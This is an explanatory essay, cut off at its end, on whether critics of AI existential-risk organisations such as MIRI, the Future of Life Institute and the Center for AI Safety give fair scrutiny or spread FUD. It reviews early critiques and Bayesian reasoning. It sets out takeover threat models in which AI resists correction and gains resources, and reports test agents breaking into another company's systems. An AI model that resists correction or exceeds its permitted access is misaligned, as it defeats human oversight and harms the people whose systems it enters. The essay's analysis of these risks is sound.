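# Criticism of AI existential-risk organisations: fair scrutiny, or fear, uncertainty and doubt?

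## What does it mean to accuse an AI safety organisation of spreading fear?

A number of nonprofit organisations warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, or leave people alive but with permanently and drastically reduced prospects. People who work on the problem call this AI existential risk. The organisations study it, fund research on it and campaign for laws to reduce it. They have had critics since at least 2010, when the oldest of them was a small organisation called the Singularity Institute. Some critics think the danger is far-fetched. Others accuse the organisations of frightening the public to win money, attention or regulation, and often call this FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt), a term from the computer industry. Defenders of the organisations make much the same charge against the critics, saying that they sow doubt to protect an industry, or attack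 motives without addressing the arguments.

### Where "fear, uncertainty and doubt" comes from

Gene Amdahl designed mainframe computers at IBM, then left and founded a competing company. He complained that IBM's salespeople instilled fear, uncertainty and doubt (FUD) in customers who were considering buying his machines. According to Eric Raymond's entry *FUD* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the salespeople promised good things to customers who stayed with IBM and hinted at trouble ahead for competitors' equipment. After 1990 people used the term mostly for Microsoft's tactics, and eventually for any disinformation that a firm uses against its competitors.

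Amdahl, whom writers often credit with inventing the term "FUD" in the mid-1970s, may well have adopted an existing phrase and applied it to a particular target. The words "fear, uncertainty and doubt" had appeared together in print since the 1920s. In *fud*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2026) reported that a local recreation district used the abbreviation in *The Sacramento Bee* on 15 September 1975. Its advertisement for an educational seminar asked readers whether they suffered from a "FUD" complex. The earliest use by Amdahl that O'Toole cited is from March 1979, when *Computer Weekly* reported a public quarrel between him and an IBM executive. Amdahl's much-quoted definition was printed in a 1991 dictionary, but O'Toole did not know where it had first appeared.

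Amdahl objected to salespeople hinting that customers might regret buying his machine. These hints worked even though they gave customers nothing to check. A customer could have checked a specific claim, such as that the machine failed on a certain job.

### What separates FUD from a warning

The fullest attempt to distinguish fearmongering from fair warning comes from computer security, which has its own long history of alarm. In *FUD*, Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2016) defined the term as non-falsifiable claims that promote fear, uncertainty or doubt. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Their main example is the claim that cybercrime costs a trillion dollars. They asked who had lost the money and where the cybercrime billionaires were. They thought that asking where such a figure came from and how anyone would measure it is usually enough to undermine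 it.

They also explain why a little exaggeration in a good cause can do harm. When some people inflate one threat a thousandfold, a threat that others have inflated only tenfold looks small, and nobody can tell where to spend money. Bad figures also discourage researchers from producing better ones, since few will pay to measure what everybody thinks they already know.

That definition does not require intent, but others do. Citizendium's *Fear, uncertainty and doubt* says FUD requires someone to encourage these feelings deliberately in order to manipulate opinion, while healthy scepticism may contain all of them innocently. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because intent is hard to prove and content is comparatively easy to examine. A sincere person can also pass on a number that has no basis. A workable definition therefore depends mainly on support, and treats FUD as vague or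 unsupported alarm that someone spreads to steer other people's decisions.

By that definition, spreading fear is not wrong in itself. A volcanologist who tells a town to evacuate intends to frighten people and change what they do. Nobody calls this FUD, because she can show them the tremor readings and say what readings would mean they could go home.

The best-known AI warning is harder to classify. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, more than 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found the methods behind present-day AI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The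 statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Taken alone, it fails the test that Florêncio and colleagues proposed. But it is a claim about priorities, and the center offered the signatures as evidence that worry was widespread among experts, which they do show. Whether the worry is justified depends on arguments and experiments that the statement left out.

### A charge that runs both ways

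In a June article in *Tech Futures*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) accused the AI companies themselves of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. IBM disparaged its competitors' products, whereas AI companies, in his account, stress the danger of their own. He cited OpenAI, which in 2019 held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Anthropic, which in April 2026 declined to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. He argued that companies do this to persuade the public that only the firm that built a dangerous system can be trusted to manage it.

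Kherroubi Garcia also quoted, among these company statements, a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter is an odd fit because the institute is a nonprofit with no model to sell, and it was asking the companies to stop. A theory of why companies advertise danger does not explain why an outsider would, yet much criticism of AI-risk organisations extends it to outsiders in this way.

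The countercharge has a different origin. Tobacco companies spent decades exaggerating scientific uncertainty about smoking to delay regulation, which historians call manufactured doubt. Downes, in *The Man Who Studies the Spread of Ignorance*, treated FUD as the technology industry's older name for the same deliberate spreading of ignorance, and noted that it can pass for balanced debate. An AI investor who fears regulation would clearly benefit if people believed that the risk was imaginary or that those warning of it were corrupt. A critic who only insinuates things about an organisation's funders is also raising an alarm that nobody can check, so the definition applies to that critic as much as to a campaigner who invents a statistic.

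### The organisations and the companies

Three research groups come up repeatedly in the dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI since the 2000s. MIRI now argues mainly for an international halt. METR measures what AI systems can do without human help, such as how long a task they can finish. Redwood Research works on ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its users.

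The campaigners are the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, which also does research. ControlAI lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute has gone further than its 2023 letter and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that over 50,000 people had signed this later call.

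Much of the money comes from two funders. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Many of the people involved come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, or from the rationalist community, which formed online around Yudkowsky's writing. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, the two communities overlap heavily in members and ideas.

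AI companies issue warnings as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay on what he called the "real danger" of superhuman AI. Unlike a campaigner, he sells the product, and telling investors that a model is dangerously capable also tells them that it is capable. Rules that a large firm can afford may also keep out a small one. When established firms shape the rules for that purpose, economists call it regulatory capture. Quartz read the January essay as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. But companies also have reasons not to issue warnings, which can drive away customers and bring on regulation they would rather avoid.

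Nonprofits also have interests, since their donors give because they think the danger is serious, and their staff would lose their jobs if donors stopped thinking so. Florêncio and colleagues, following the economist Peter Reuter, observed that inflated numbers are common where somebody gains from high figures and nobody gains from low or accurate ones. The first half of that condition holds for AI-risk organisations, but the second does not, because an industry with a great deal of money at stake would benefit if their claims were refuted.

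AI safety organisations disagree most clearly about what should happen next. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence work to stop. Anthropic wants to continue under better safeguards and set an example for rivals to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers extinction a real possibility, objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy draws other firms into the race as well as spreading good practices. Criticism from people who share the concern about extinction is easy to miss if one treats the companies and the nonprofits as a single lobby. The companies' staff are another distinct group. In 2024, The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns in public.

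### The basic argument

Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have each given versions of the case for AI existential risk. They differ in detail, but most come down to something like this:

1. Developers are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including AI research, and they may succeed.
2. Developers train these systems and do not write out their goals line by line. Nobody has a reliable method for giving a very capable system the intended goals, or for checking which goals it has.
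3. For almost any goal, it helps a system to keep running, to gain resources and to avoid correction. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore tend to work against people who tried to stop it.
4. If such systems were capable enough, people would lose that contest, and the loss could be permanent or fatal to everyone.
5. Competition between companies and between countries pushes developers to go ahead before they have solved these problems.

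The conclusion is that AI carries a risk of extinction large enough to deserve urgent attention. People who accept every step of the argument still disagree widely about how large the risk is.

### Four kinds of criticism

Some critics say the claim is improbable. They deny one of the steps in the argument, point out that the argument needs every step to be true, or observe that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. They are disputing the claim's prior probability, which is how likely it is before one looks at the particular evidence for it.

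A separate complaint is that the evidence is weak. Someone may accept that AI could in principle kill everyone and still object that the evidence consists of thought experiments, contrived laboratory tests and forecasts that no observation could contradict. New evidence can answer this objection, but it does less to persuade someone who thinks the prior probability of such a catastrophe is close to zero.

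The accusation can also be about motive. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group that studies the harms of existing AI, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Critics who question motives disagree about what the companies want. The editors who introduced Kherroubi Garcia's article held that FUD helps companies avoid regulation, while others accuse the same firms of frightening governments into regulating. A theory of motive explains rather little if it fits both firms that resist rules and firms that ask for them. Rejecting a claim merely because of who makes it or who paid for it is the genetic fallacy, but motive is relevant to testimony. If a company reports alarming results from a model that outsiders cannot examine, readers have only its word to go on, and it is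 reasonable to ask what the company gains.

Finally, critics say the warning does harm whether or not it is true. Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from harms AI already causes, such as the exploitation of workers and the use of stolen data. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be as reckless to attend only to present harms as to ignore them. The risk may be real even if Baker is right about the distraction, and a false warning might do some good by accident.

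Only the criticisms that the risk is improbable or the evidence weak bear directly on whether AI threatens human survival. Accusing an organisation of FUD ordinarily means claiming both that its evidence is weak and that its motive is suspect. Showing one does not establish the other, because many well-funded warnings have been correct and honest people have often feared dangers that did not exist.

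### July to September 2026

Three events in the summer of 2026 moved this dispute from specialist forums into mainstream news. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken into another company's systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* counted 1,134 signers at first, and there were soon more than 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which gave some support to anyone who suspected a corporate exercise. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was harder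 to fit with that suspicion. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts. He had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*, though he also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and acknowledged that earlier warnings had brought Anthropic accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic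 had by then filed confidential draft papers for a possible share listing. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and readers of the essay were divided between those who saw a marketing ploy ahead of the listing and those who thought Amodei had asked for far too little.

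## Was the early criticism of the Singularity Institute fair?

Four people published substantial criticism of the Singularity Institute between 2010 and 2012, and much of it can now be checked. The institute was then a charity with a few staff and a budget of roughly half a million dollars a year. Its staff expected somebody to eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outperforms people at every kind of thinking that matters. They thought it would wipe out humanity unless its designers first worked out mathematically how to give it goals that people could live with. They called a machine with such goals Friendly AI.

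The critics were an amateur, a graduate student, an AI researcher and a charity evaluator. None was an outright opponent. The amateur gave the institute money and the AI researcher was one of its advisers, so their criticism is hard to describe as an industry's attempt to sow doubt.

### "A castle in the air"

Alexander Kruel posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, and counted himself among its uneducated but concerned readers. In August 2010 he asked, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, how an outsider should judge the institute, then abbreviated SIAI. He could follow most of the individual arguments but could not tell how much confidence they deserved, because each estimate seemed to rest on other estimates and he found no data behind them. He called this a castle in the air. No third party had examined the reasoning and there was no peer review, yet people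 were donating considerable sums. He also wondered why, if Yudkowsky was right, well-informed people such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not alarmed.

Yudkowsky replied hurriedly to nearly every point and asked other readers to supply the links. On the claim that an AI could improve itself very quickly, he referred Kruel to his debate with Hanson. When Kruel said that he could not judge such uncertain matters, Yudkowsky asked whether he had better data and said that suspending judgment "is not a realistic policy". He thought Kruel underestimated how hard it is to get scientists to read very long arguments, since reviewers would gain no prestige from doing so. It did not trouble him that some experts were unworried, because he thought good reasoning was rare and one mistake could derail it. He also said Kruel had not read enough of the key material to judge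 the case for himself.

This is partly right, because a person with money to give must decide what to do with it, and keeping it is also a choice. But someone who must decide can still be very unsure, and asking for better data does not show that the original estimate was good. Kruel made this point by saying that if somebody told him a new particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would want to know where the figure came from and what independent experts thought of it. Another commenter replied that nobody sane would run that experiment, so the evidence had to come from sound reasoning about known physics. That is fair, but outsiders can also check reasoning, and Kruel's complaint was that none had.

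Yudkowsky's remark about reviewers explains why the institute lacked peer review, but the obstacle proved smaller than he suggested. By 2012 the institute expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in one year than in all its previous years combined.

Much of the discussion concerned whether Kruel had done the reading. He had certainly got some things wrong, such as writing as if the institute predicted "exponential" progress, which was the futurist Ray Kurzweil's theme and which Yudkowsky specifically denied. One commenter said that Kruel just wanted a brochure. Kruel answered that he knew the arguments and was repeating what academics had told him when he tried to interest them. They said they had skimmed the site and found an internal logic but no references. Another commenter flatly refused to believe that Kruel understood the arguments.

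Telling a critic to read more is reasonable if the reading is manageable and settles the matter. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is more than 300 pages long in book form, and it did not persuade Hanson. A diligent reader could finish it and still agree with him.

Yudkowsky also offered a shorter defence, calling his main claims "antipredictions" because they only deny somebody else's unjustified expectation. He argued that very few of the minds people might build would care about human beings, so anyone who expects a friendly one is making the bold claim. A critic replied that this worked only against the robots of science fiction. Another problem is that engineers do not pick minds at random. How much this weakens his argument depends on how well they can control what they build, and people still disagree about that.

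Kruel continued his questioning in November with *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which asked for the institute's actual decision procedure, the probabilities it used and an account of how it had arrived at them. In 2011 he began sending AI researchers a list of questions about risk and posting their answers on LessWrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told him that he ranked AI as the greatest danger this century. Kruel published this answer, although it undercut his own suggestion that nobody else was worried.

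### The charge that Yudkowsky put people off

A mathematics student who posted as multifoliaterose (Jonah S. on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell) agreed that extinction risks deserved far more attention, but he thought Yudkowsky was putting people off the subject. His *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) quoted Yudkowsky saying that, if a meteorite struck him, a colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Clever people at the student's graduate school had read such claims, decided that Yudkowsky was not credible, and become less willing to think about extinction risks. He therefore believed that donating to the institute did net harm, and he advised donors to withhold their money until the staff took more care. Carl Shulman, who worked on the same risks, thought that the institute's overall effect on the cause was positive.

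Neither man had measured anything, and the student was generalising from the mathematicians he had met. That was too little to support his claim of net harm, which required the people Yudkowsky repelled to matter more than the people he recruited. Other readers did recognise the problem. One wrote that LessWrong's writings had convinced him to take such risks more seriously, but that a recent row had made the site look like a cult. The row had ended with a popular contributor, Roko, leaving.

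Some commenters also looked into the institute's finances. According to its tax return, it paid Yudkowsky $88,610 in 2008, when the median income in his town was around $69,000. That is a comfortable salary, but an able programmer in California had easier ways to get rich.

In a companion post, the student examined the institute's claim that AI was the best risk for it to work on. That claim requires comparing AI with nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and he knew of no numerical comparison that the institute had published. He saw no reason to expect superhuman AI within the one to ten decades that Yudkowsky had suggested. He also objected to any appeal to Yudkowsky's intelligence, citing Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, whose ideas about how to save humanity the student considered badly misguided.

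*The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) was more personal. In it the student wrote that Yudkowsky appeared to think himself nearly the most important person in history, and that anyone who believed this of himself without having visibly changed humanity's fate was suffering from delusions of grandeur. A reader replied that if AI threatens everyone, Friendly AI would prevent the disaster, and hardly anybody is working on it, then whoever contributes even a little is doing unusually important work and is not deluded to think so. The only step in this argument that concerns Yudkowsky himself is whether his work really contributes. The other steps are claims about the world, which no diagnosis of his character could refute. The student agreed with almost all of the reader's argument.

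He also complained that the institute's staff did not welcome criticism, and that readers had voted one of his replies down until the site hid it. The record on this is mixed. Readers rated his posts well, giving the one on other risks a net score of 40 points and the one on self-doubt 28. By his own account, one staff member had corresponded with him at length and another had thanked him. But some of the answers were sharp. Under *Transparency and Accountability*, where he said that donors should assume the worst about secretive charities, someone challenged him to define "the worst" and bet on it. A monthly donor wrote that this reply had done more than anything else to persuade them to stop giving.

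In October 2010 the student published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, in which he called his series of posts a failure in one sense, because he had lectured others about public relations and then neglected his own. In notes added in February 2014, he went further, writing that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative and that his criticisms no longer applied to it. He still considered his concerns about credibility legitimate, though less important than he had thought.

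### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI. The institute had helped fund his project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research there. In 2010, people who shared the institute's views began telling him on his blog that he might kill everyone. One wrote that proceeding without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust", though Goertzel doubted that this person had any direct connection with the institute.

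In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could conceivably do this, but rejected the claim that it was highly likely. He said he had never seen a clear argument for that claim, despite having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

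So he put together an argument himself, in four steps. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly the right values might still go badly wrong. Once a machine was clever enough, it would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, which is known as a hard takeoff. People would very likely not survive a hard takeoff from any design that was not provably Friendly.

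Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that point. He did not believe anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because a proof would need an exact definition of safety, which nobody had, and assumptions about physics that might turn out to be false. He wanted researchers to build simple systems, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to continue or pause.

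He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since the institute's view implied that he should stop work. But he disclosed that interest, and his arguments do not depend on it. His appeal to authority was weaker. He listed Nick Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, but four years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a very similar idea should be taken seriously.

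Some LessWrong readers debated the substance of Goertzel's post. One suggested that a superior machine would still profit from trading with people, as a rich country profits from trading with a poor one. Others replied that the theory of trade assumes one party cannot take the other apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces.

Kruel was more concerned with how the institute's supporters behaved. Under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he had written that the evidence did not justify giving people nightmares and asking them for most of their money. A defender replied that plenty of organisations ask for donations, and that it was odd to want Yudkowsky to censor his opinions so that others could sleep. Kruel said he had never disputed anyone's right to ask, but thought it irresponsible to worry people that much on so little evidence.

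The strength of this objection depends on what the institute had told its donors. It had explained its reasons at great length rather than hinting at them. Kruel was right, though, that it had not given the probabilities donors needed to judge whether the fear was proportionate. Still, at least some donors had made up their own minds. One told Kruel that they had covered more than 3% of the institute's yearly costs. This donor thought the institute very likely to fail but could find no other group that came close, and so was not much like the customers whom IBM's salespeople frightened.

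By January 2012, relations had improved enough for the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, to hold a public exchange with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

### Karnofsky's review: the argument

GiveWell recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking it about the institute. In an interview with the institute's staff, GiveWell (2011) asked whether existing donors should "hold" or "sell", that is, keep giving or stop. The interviewer agreed in the same conversation that an AGI with the wrong goals was an existential risk.

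In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, posted a much longer assessment to LessWrong, titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He advised against donating and said that the institute's plan, if it had any effect on the risk of extinction, would increase it. He did not say that the institute was frightening people about nothing.

Karnofsky imagined a case in which the institute designs what it believes to be a Friendly AGI, has a formal argument for its safety, gets 100 of the world's most capable people to check that argument, and then switches the machine on. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The institute itself taught that a small error in the machine's goals would be fatal, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He cited the experience of cryptographers, who have often proved a system secure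 and then found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security.

Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He described tools and agents as sharing a first step, in which the program calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has. A tool then displays the answer with an explanation, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that if programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose to display the answer, and that a program that only displays results has no goal in the world that deceiving its user would serve. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he expected AGI to do so by default, and he complained that the institute had published practically nothing to explain why AGI must be an agent.

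He considered the objection that people would race to build agents to gain power. He answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would be a better defence. Another objection was that an AI would become an agent by rewriting its own code, but he thought that software capable of this would already be useful as a tool.

Karnofsky also argued that the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked, because it required a sudden jump to AGI from a world otherwise much like that of 2012. He thought specialised programs might transform the world first and make any theory written beforehand useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

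Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He rejected that reasoning and noted that the institute's most prominent people did too.

Karnofsky had by then read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and his debate with Hanson, and said they had little relevance to his objections. The institute could therefore no longer answer, as it had in the earlier quarrel with Kruel, that its critic had not done the reading.

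### Karnofsky's review: the organisation

Karnofsky counted the institute's failure to produce clear arguments as evidence of poor competence, because it existed partly to persuade people. He also found no impressive endorsements of its specific views. Supporters mentioned Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no statement from either man agreeing with those views, and after watching them speak he suspected that they did not.

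He also thought the institute avoided tests it might fail. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they reasoned better than other people, but they had few of the achievements one would expect from better reasoners. He feared this belief led them to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality. As far as he could see, they spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and little on AI. Someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

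He took some care to be fair. He relied only on public information, showed Muehlhauser a draft, and said what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

Unusually for the head of a charity that had just received a bad review, Muehlhauser said that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writings. He put tool AI in the second group. He then listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database, staff worklogs and a list of its research problems, all of which it had lacked. It was starting to follow its accountant's advice, which it had previously ignored. Three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts, which nobody had watched closely enough to notice the theft. People who wanted the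 basic case for AI risk in plain language could now read a short introduction, instead of more than a million words of Yudkowsky's essays or an academic chapter. By including that last change, Muehlhauser conceded much of what Kruel had asked for in 2010.

Yudkowsky argued in the comments that the improvements could not have happened without the money that kept the institute going until it found somebody able to run it. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that most of the remedies were cheap and came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He blamed "a gap in general rationality". When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He admitted that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate.

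A commenter with experience of several small charities thought all this was normal for a young organisation. Another worried that staff who had ignored well-known basics of management might have ignored the basics of AI too. The mismanagement is a fair reason to hesitate before trusting them with a large project, but it is weak evidence about AI, since a badly kept donor database has no bearing on how a superhuman machine would behave.

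### What became of the review

Yudkowsky answered the tool AI objection at length that June, and Muehlhauser published a full reply to the review in July. In September 2016 Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and one of the three was the importance of risks from advanced AI. He wrote that he had once assumed the experts had good reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He stopped believing this after he got to know the field better and saw how it received Bostrom's book.

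Karnofsky's change of mind was narrower than the sceptic's conversion people sometimes describe. GiveWell had already agreed in 2011 that the danger existed, and the 2012 review called reducing extinction risk a promising cause. Karnofsky came to rank the danger much higher, but he did not announce that the institute's plan had been sound or its management good.

The grants fit this reading. By 2016, GiveWell's research into new causes had become Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led. That year it gave MIRI, as the institute was now called, $500,000, while stating strong reservations about the technical research it had reviewed. It also credited MIRI with a good influence on the wider discussion of AI risk, which counts against the student's claim that the institute was driving people away from the subject. In 2017 it granted a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside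 machine-learning researcher had thought highly of one MIRI paper. It granted about $7.7 million more in 2020. Open Philanthropy was not entirely detached from MIRI, as Muehlhauser had left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell.

The criticisms of the organisation were mostly correct. The best evidence is that its own director accepted them within hours or days and added details worse than the critics knew. They also went out of date quickly, as the student acknowledged in 2014, so anyone who repeats them about MIRI today needs new evidence.

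The criticisms of the argument have a more mixed record. Karnofsky and Goertzel were right to distrust a plan to prove a machine Friendly on paper and then switch it on. MIRI no longer proposes this and now campaigns for a halt. They were also right that researchers would learn by studying early systems, which is how most safety work is now done. Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress has held up so far, but it has not yet been tested in the case that worried the institute, in which machines do most of the research on their successors.

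Karnofsky seems to have been wrong to be confident that the question of a machine's goals would come to seem irrelevant, since developers still cannot reliably check what goals their systems have. His idea of tool AI held up better at first, because the chatbots that made AI famous mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But they did not offer the readable list of scored options he had imagined, and companies soon turned the same models into agents because customers wanted the work done for them. The OpenAI test models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were agents. Karnofsky had treated developers who race ahead with agents as reckless exceptions, but most of the industry did this.

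Kruel asked why no eminent people shared Yudkowsky's fear. That question lost its force in 2023, when Hinton and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. They endorsed the worry, but not the institute's theory or plan. Kruel's request for probabilities, and for an account of where they come from, holds up better.

In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Her brother Dario and Cari Tuna, later one of Open Philanthropy's main funders, had both read a draft of the 2012 review. A sceptic can reasonably say that Karnofsky is not a disinterested outsider on AI risk today. But he changed his mind publicly about five years before Anthropic existed, and his 2012 objections are still available, so readers can compare them with what happened.

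## Do extraordinary claims about AI need extraordinary evidence?

Sceptics often answer warnings of extinction from AI with a rule that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Human extinction would be an extraordinary event, but a claim about an extraordinary event is not necessarily an extraordinary claim. For example, hardly anybody demands extraordinary evidence for the claim that a full-scale nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, though such a war would be unprecedented.

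### From miracles to odds

The principle comes from eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, quoted an early version by the Anglican writer Arthur Ashley Sykes, who conceded in 1740 that reports of extraordinary facts lose credibility without extraordinary proof. David Hume made the argument more fully in 1748. People have seen lead fall countless times, and all of that experience is evidence against any report of a lump of lead hanging in mid-air. Hume concluded that nobody should accept a miracle on testimony unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

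The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later explained the idea with an urn of a million balls, one black and the rest white. Drawing the black ball is extraordinary because it belongs to a very small class of outcomes, and Laplace thought that more extraordinary events needed stronger proof.

Carl Sagan popularised the phrase "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation, alien spacecraft and razor blades that supposedly stayed sharp inside pyramids. According to the essay *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, he borrowed it from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who had written "proof" instead of "evidence". Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined it as unexpected, but that doesn't help much because people expect different things.

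Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the slogan into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with very low prior odds therefore needs a very high likelihood ratio before anyone should believe it. The blog post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defended Sagan's slogan in these terms, treating a probability as a degree of belief that depends on what a person already knows.

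Suppose researchers discover something about AI that is 100 times more probable if AI threatens human survival than if it does not. Few real findings are nearly that strong. Someone who had put the danger at 0.1% started with odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. Someone who had put it at 10% goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 100 to 9, or about 92%. Both people saw the same evidence, agreed on its strength and made no mistake, but one still thinks the danger unlikely while the other is nearly sure of it. To reach 92%, the first person would need evidence about 11,000 times more probable if the danger is real than if it is not.

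The evidence can accumulate from several findings. Two findings with likelihood ratios of 10 each are worth as much as one with a ratio of 100, but only if they are independent. Ten researchers who all worry because they read the same book provide much less than ten times the evidence of one.

### When is a claim extraordinary?

The principle can't settle anything about AI until somebody justifies a prior probability for the claim in question. Deming, following Hume, counts a claim as extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it, not merely because it is new or most people disagree with it. The claim that a machine could fly was never extraordinary in his sense, even though everybody had seen heavy objects fall, because those objects had no engines or wings. He complained that people use the slogan to suppress unwelcome ideas. One of his examples was the theory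 that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago, which two geologists called extraordinary although sediments of that age contain iridium and glass spherules.

By this test, extinction from AI is not an extraordinary claim. Nobody has built a superhuman machine, so there is no record of such machines behaving safely that would count against it.

Hardly any claim would be extraordinary by Deming's test. He held that a thousand failed attempts at cold fusion would count against a new attempt only if the apparatus had been identical in every respect. Most scientists would treat a thousand near-identical failures as some evidence against it. A claim can also be improbable just because it is very specific, even if no observations count against it. For example, nobody has evidence that a meteorite will miss Lisbon's main railway station next 4 March, but anyone who predicts a hit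 would need a good reason.

The claim that AI could cause extinction is more probable than any single story of how it would happen, because it covers every route. A story in which a particular kind of system escapes in a particular year and kills everyone with an engineered virus is improbable because so many details would all have to be right. Critics who refute one such scenario have therefore not refuted the general claim, and campaigners cannot treat a vivid scenario as evidence for it.

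Deming's reasoning also helps the AI-risk organisations less than it first appears to. If nobody has built such a machine, nobody has direct observations supporting their claim either.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

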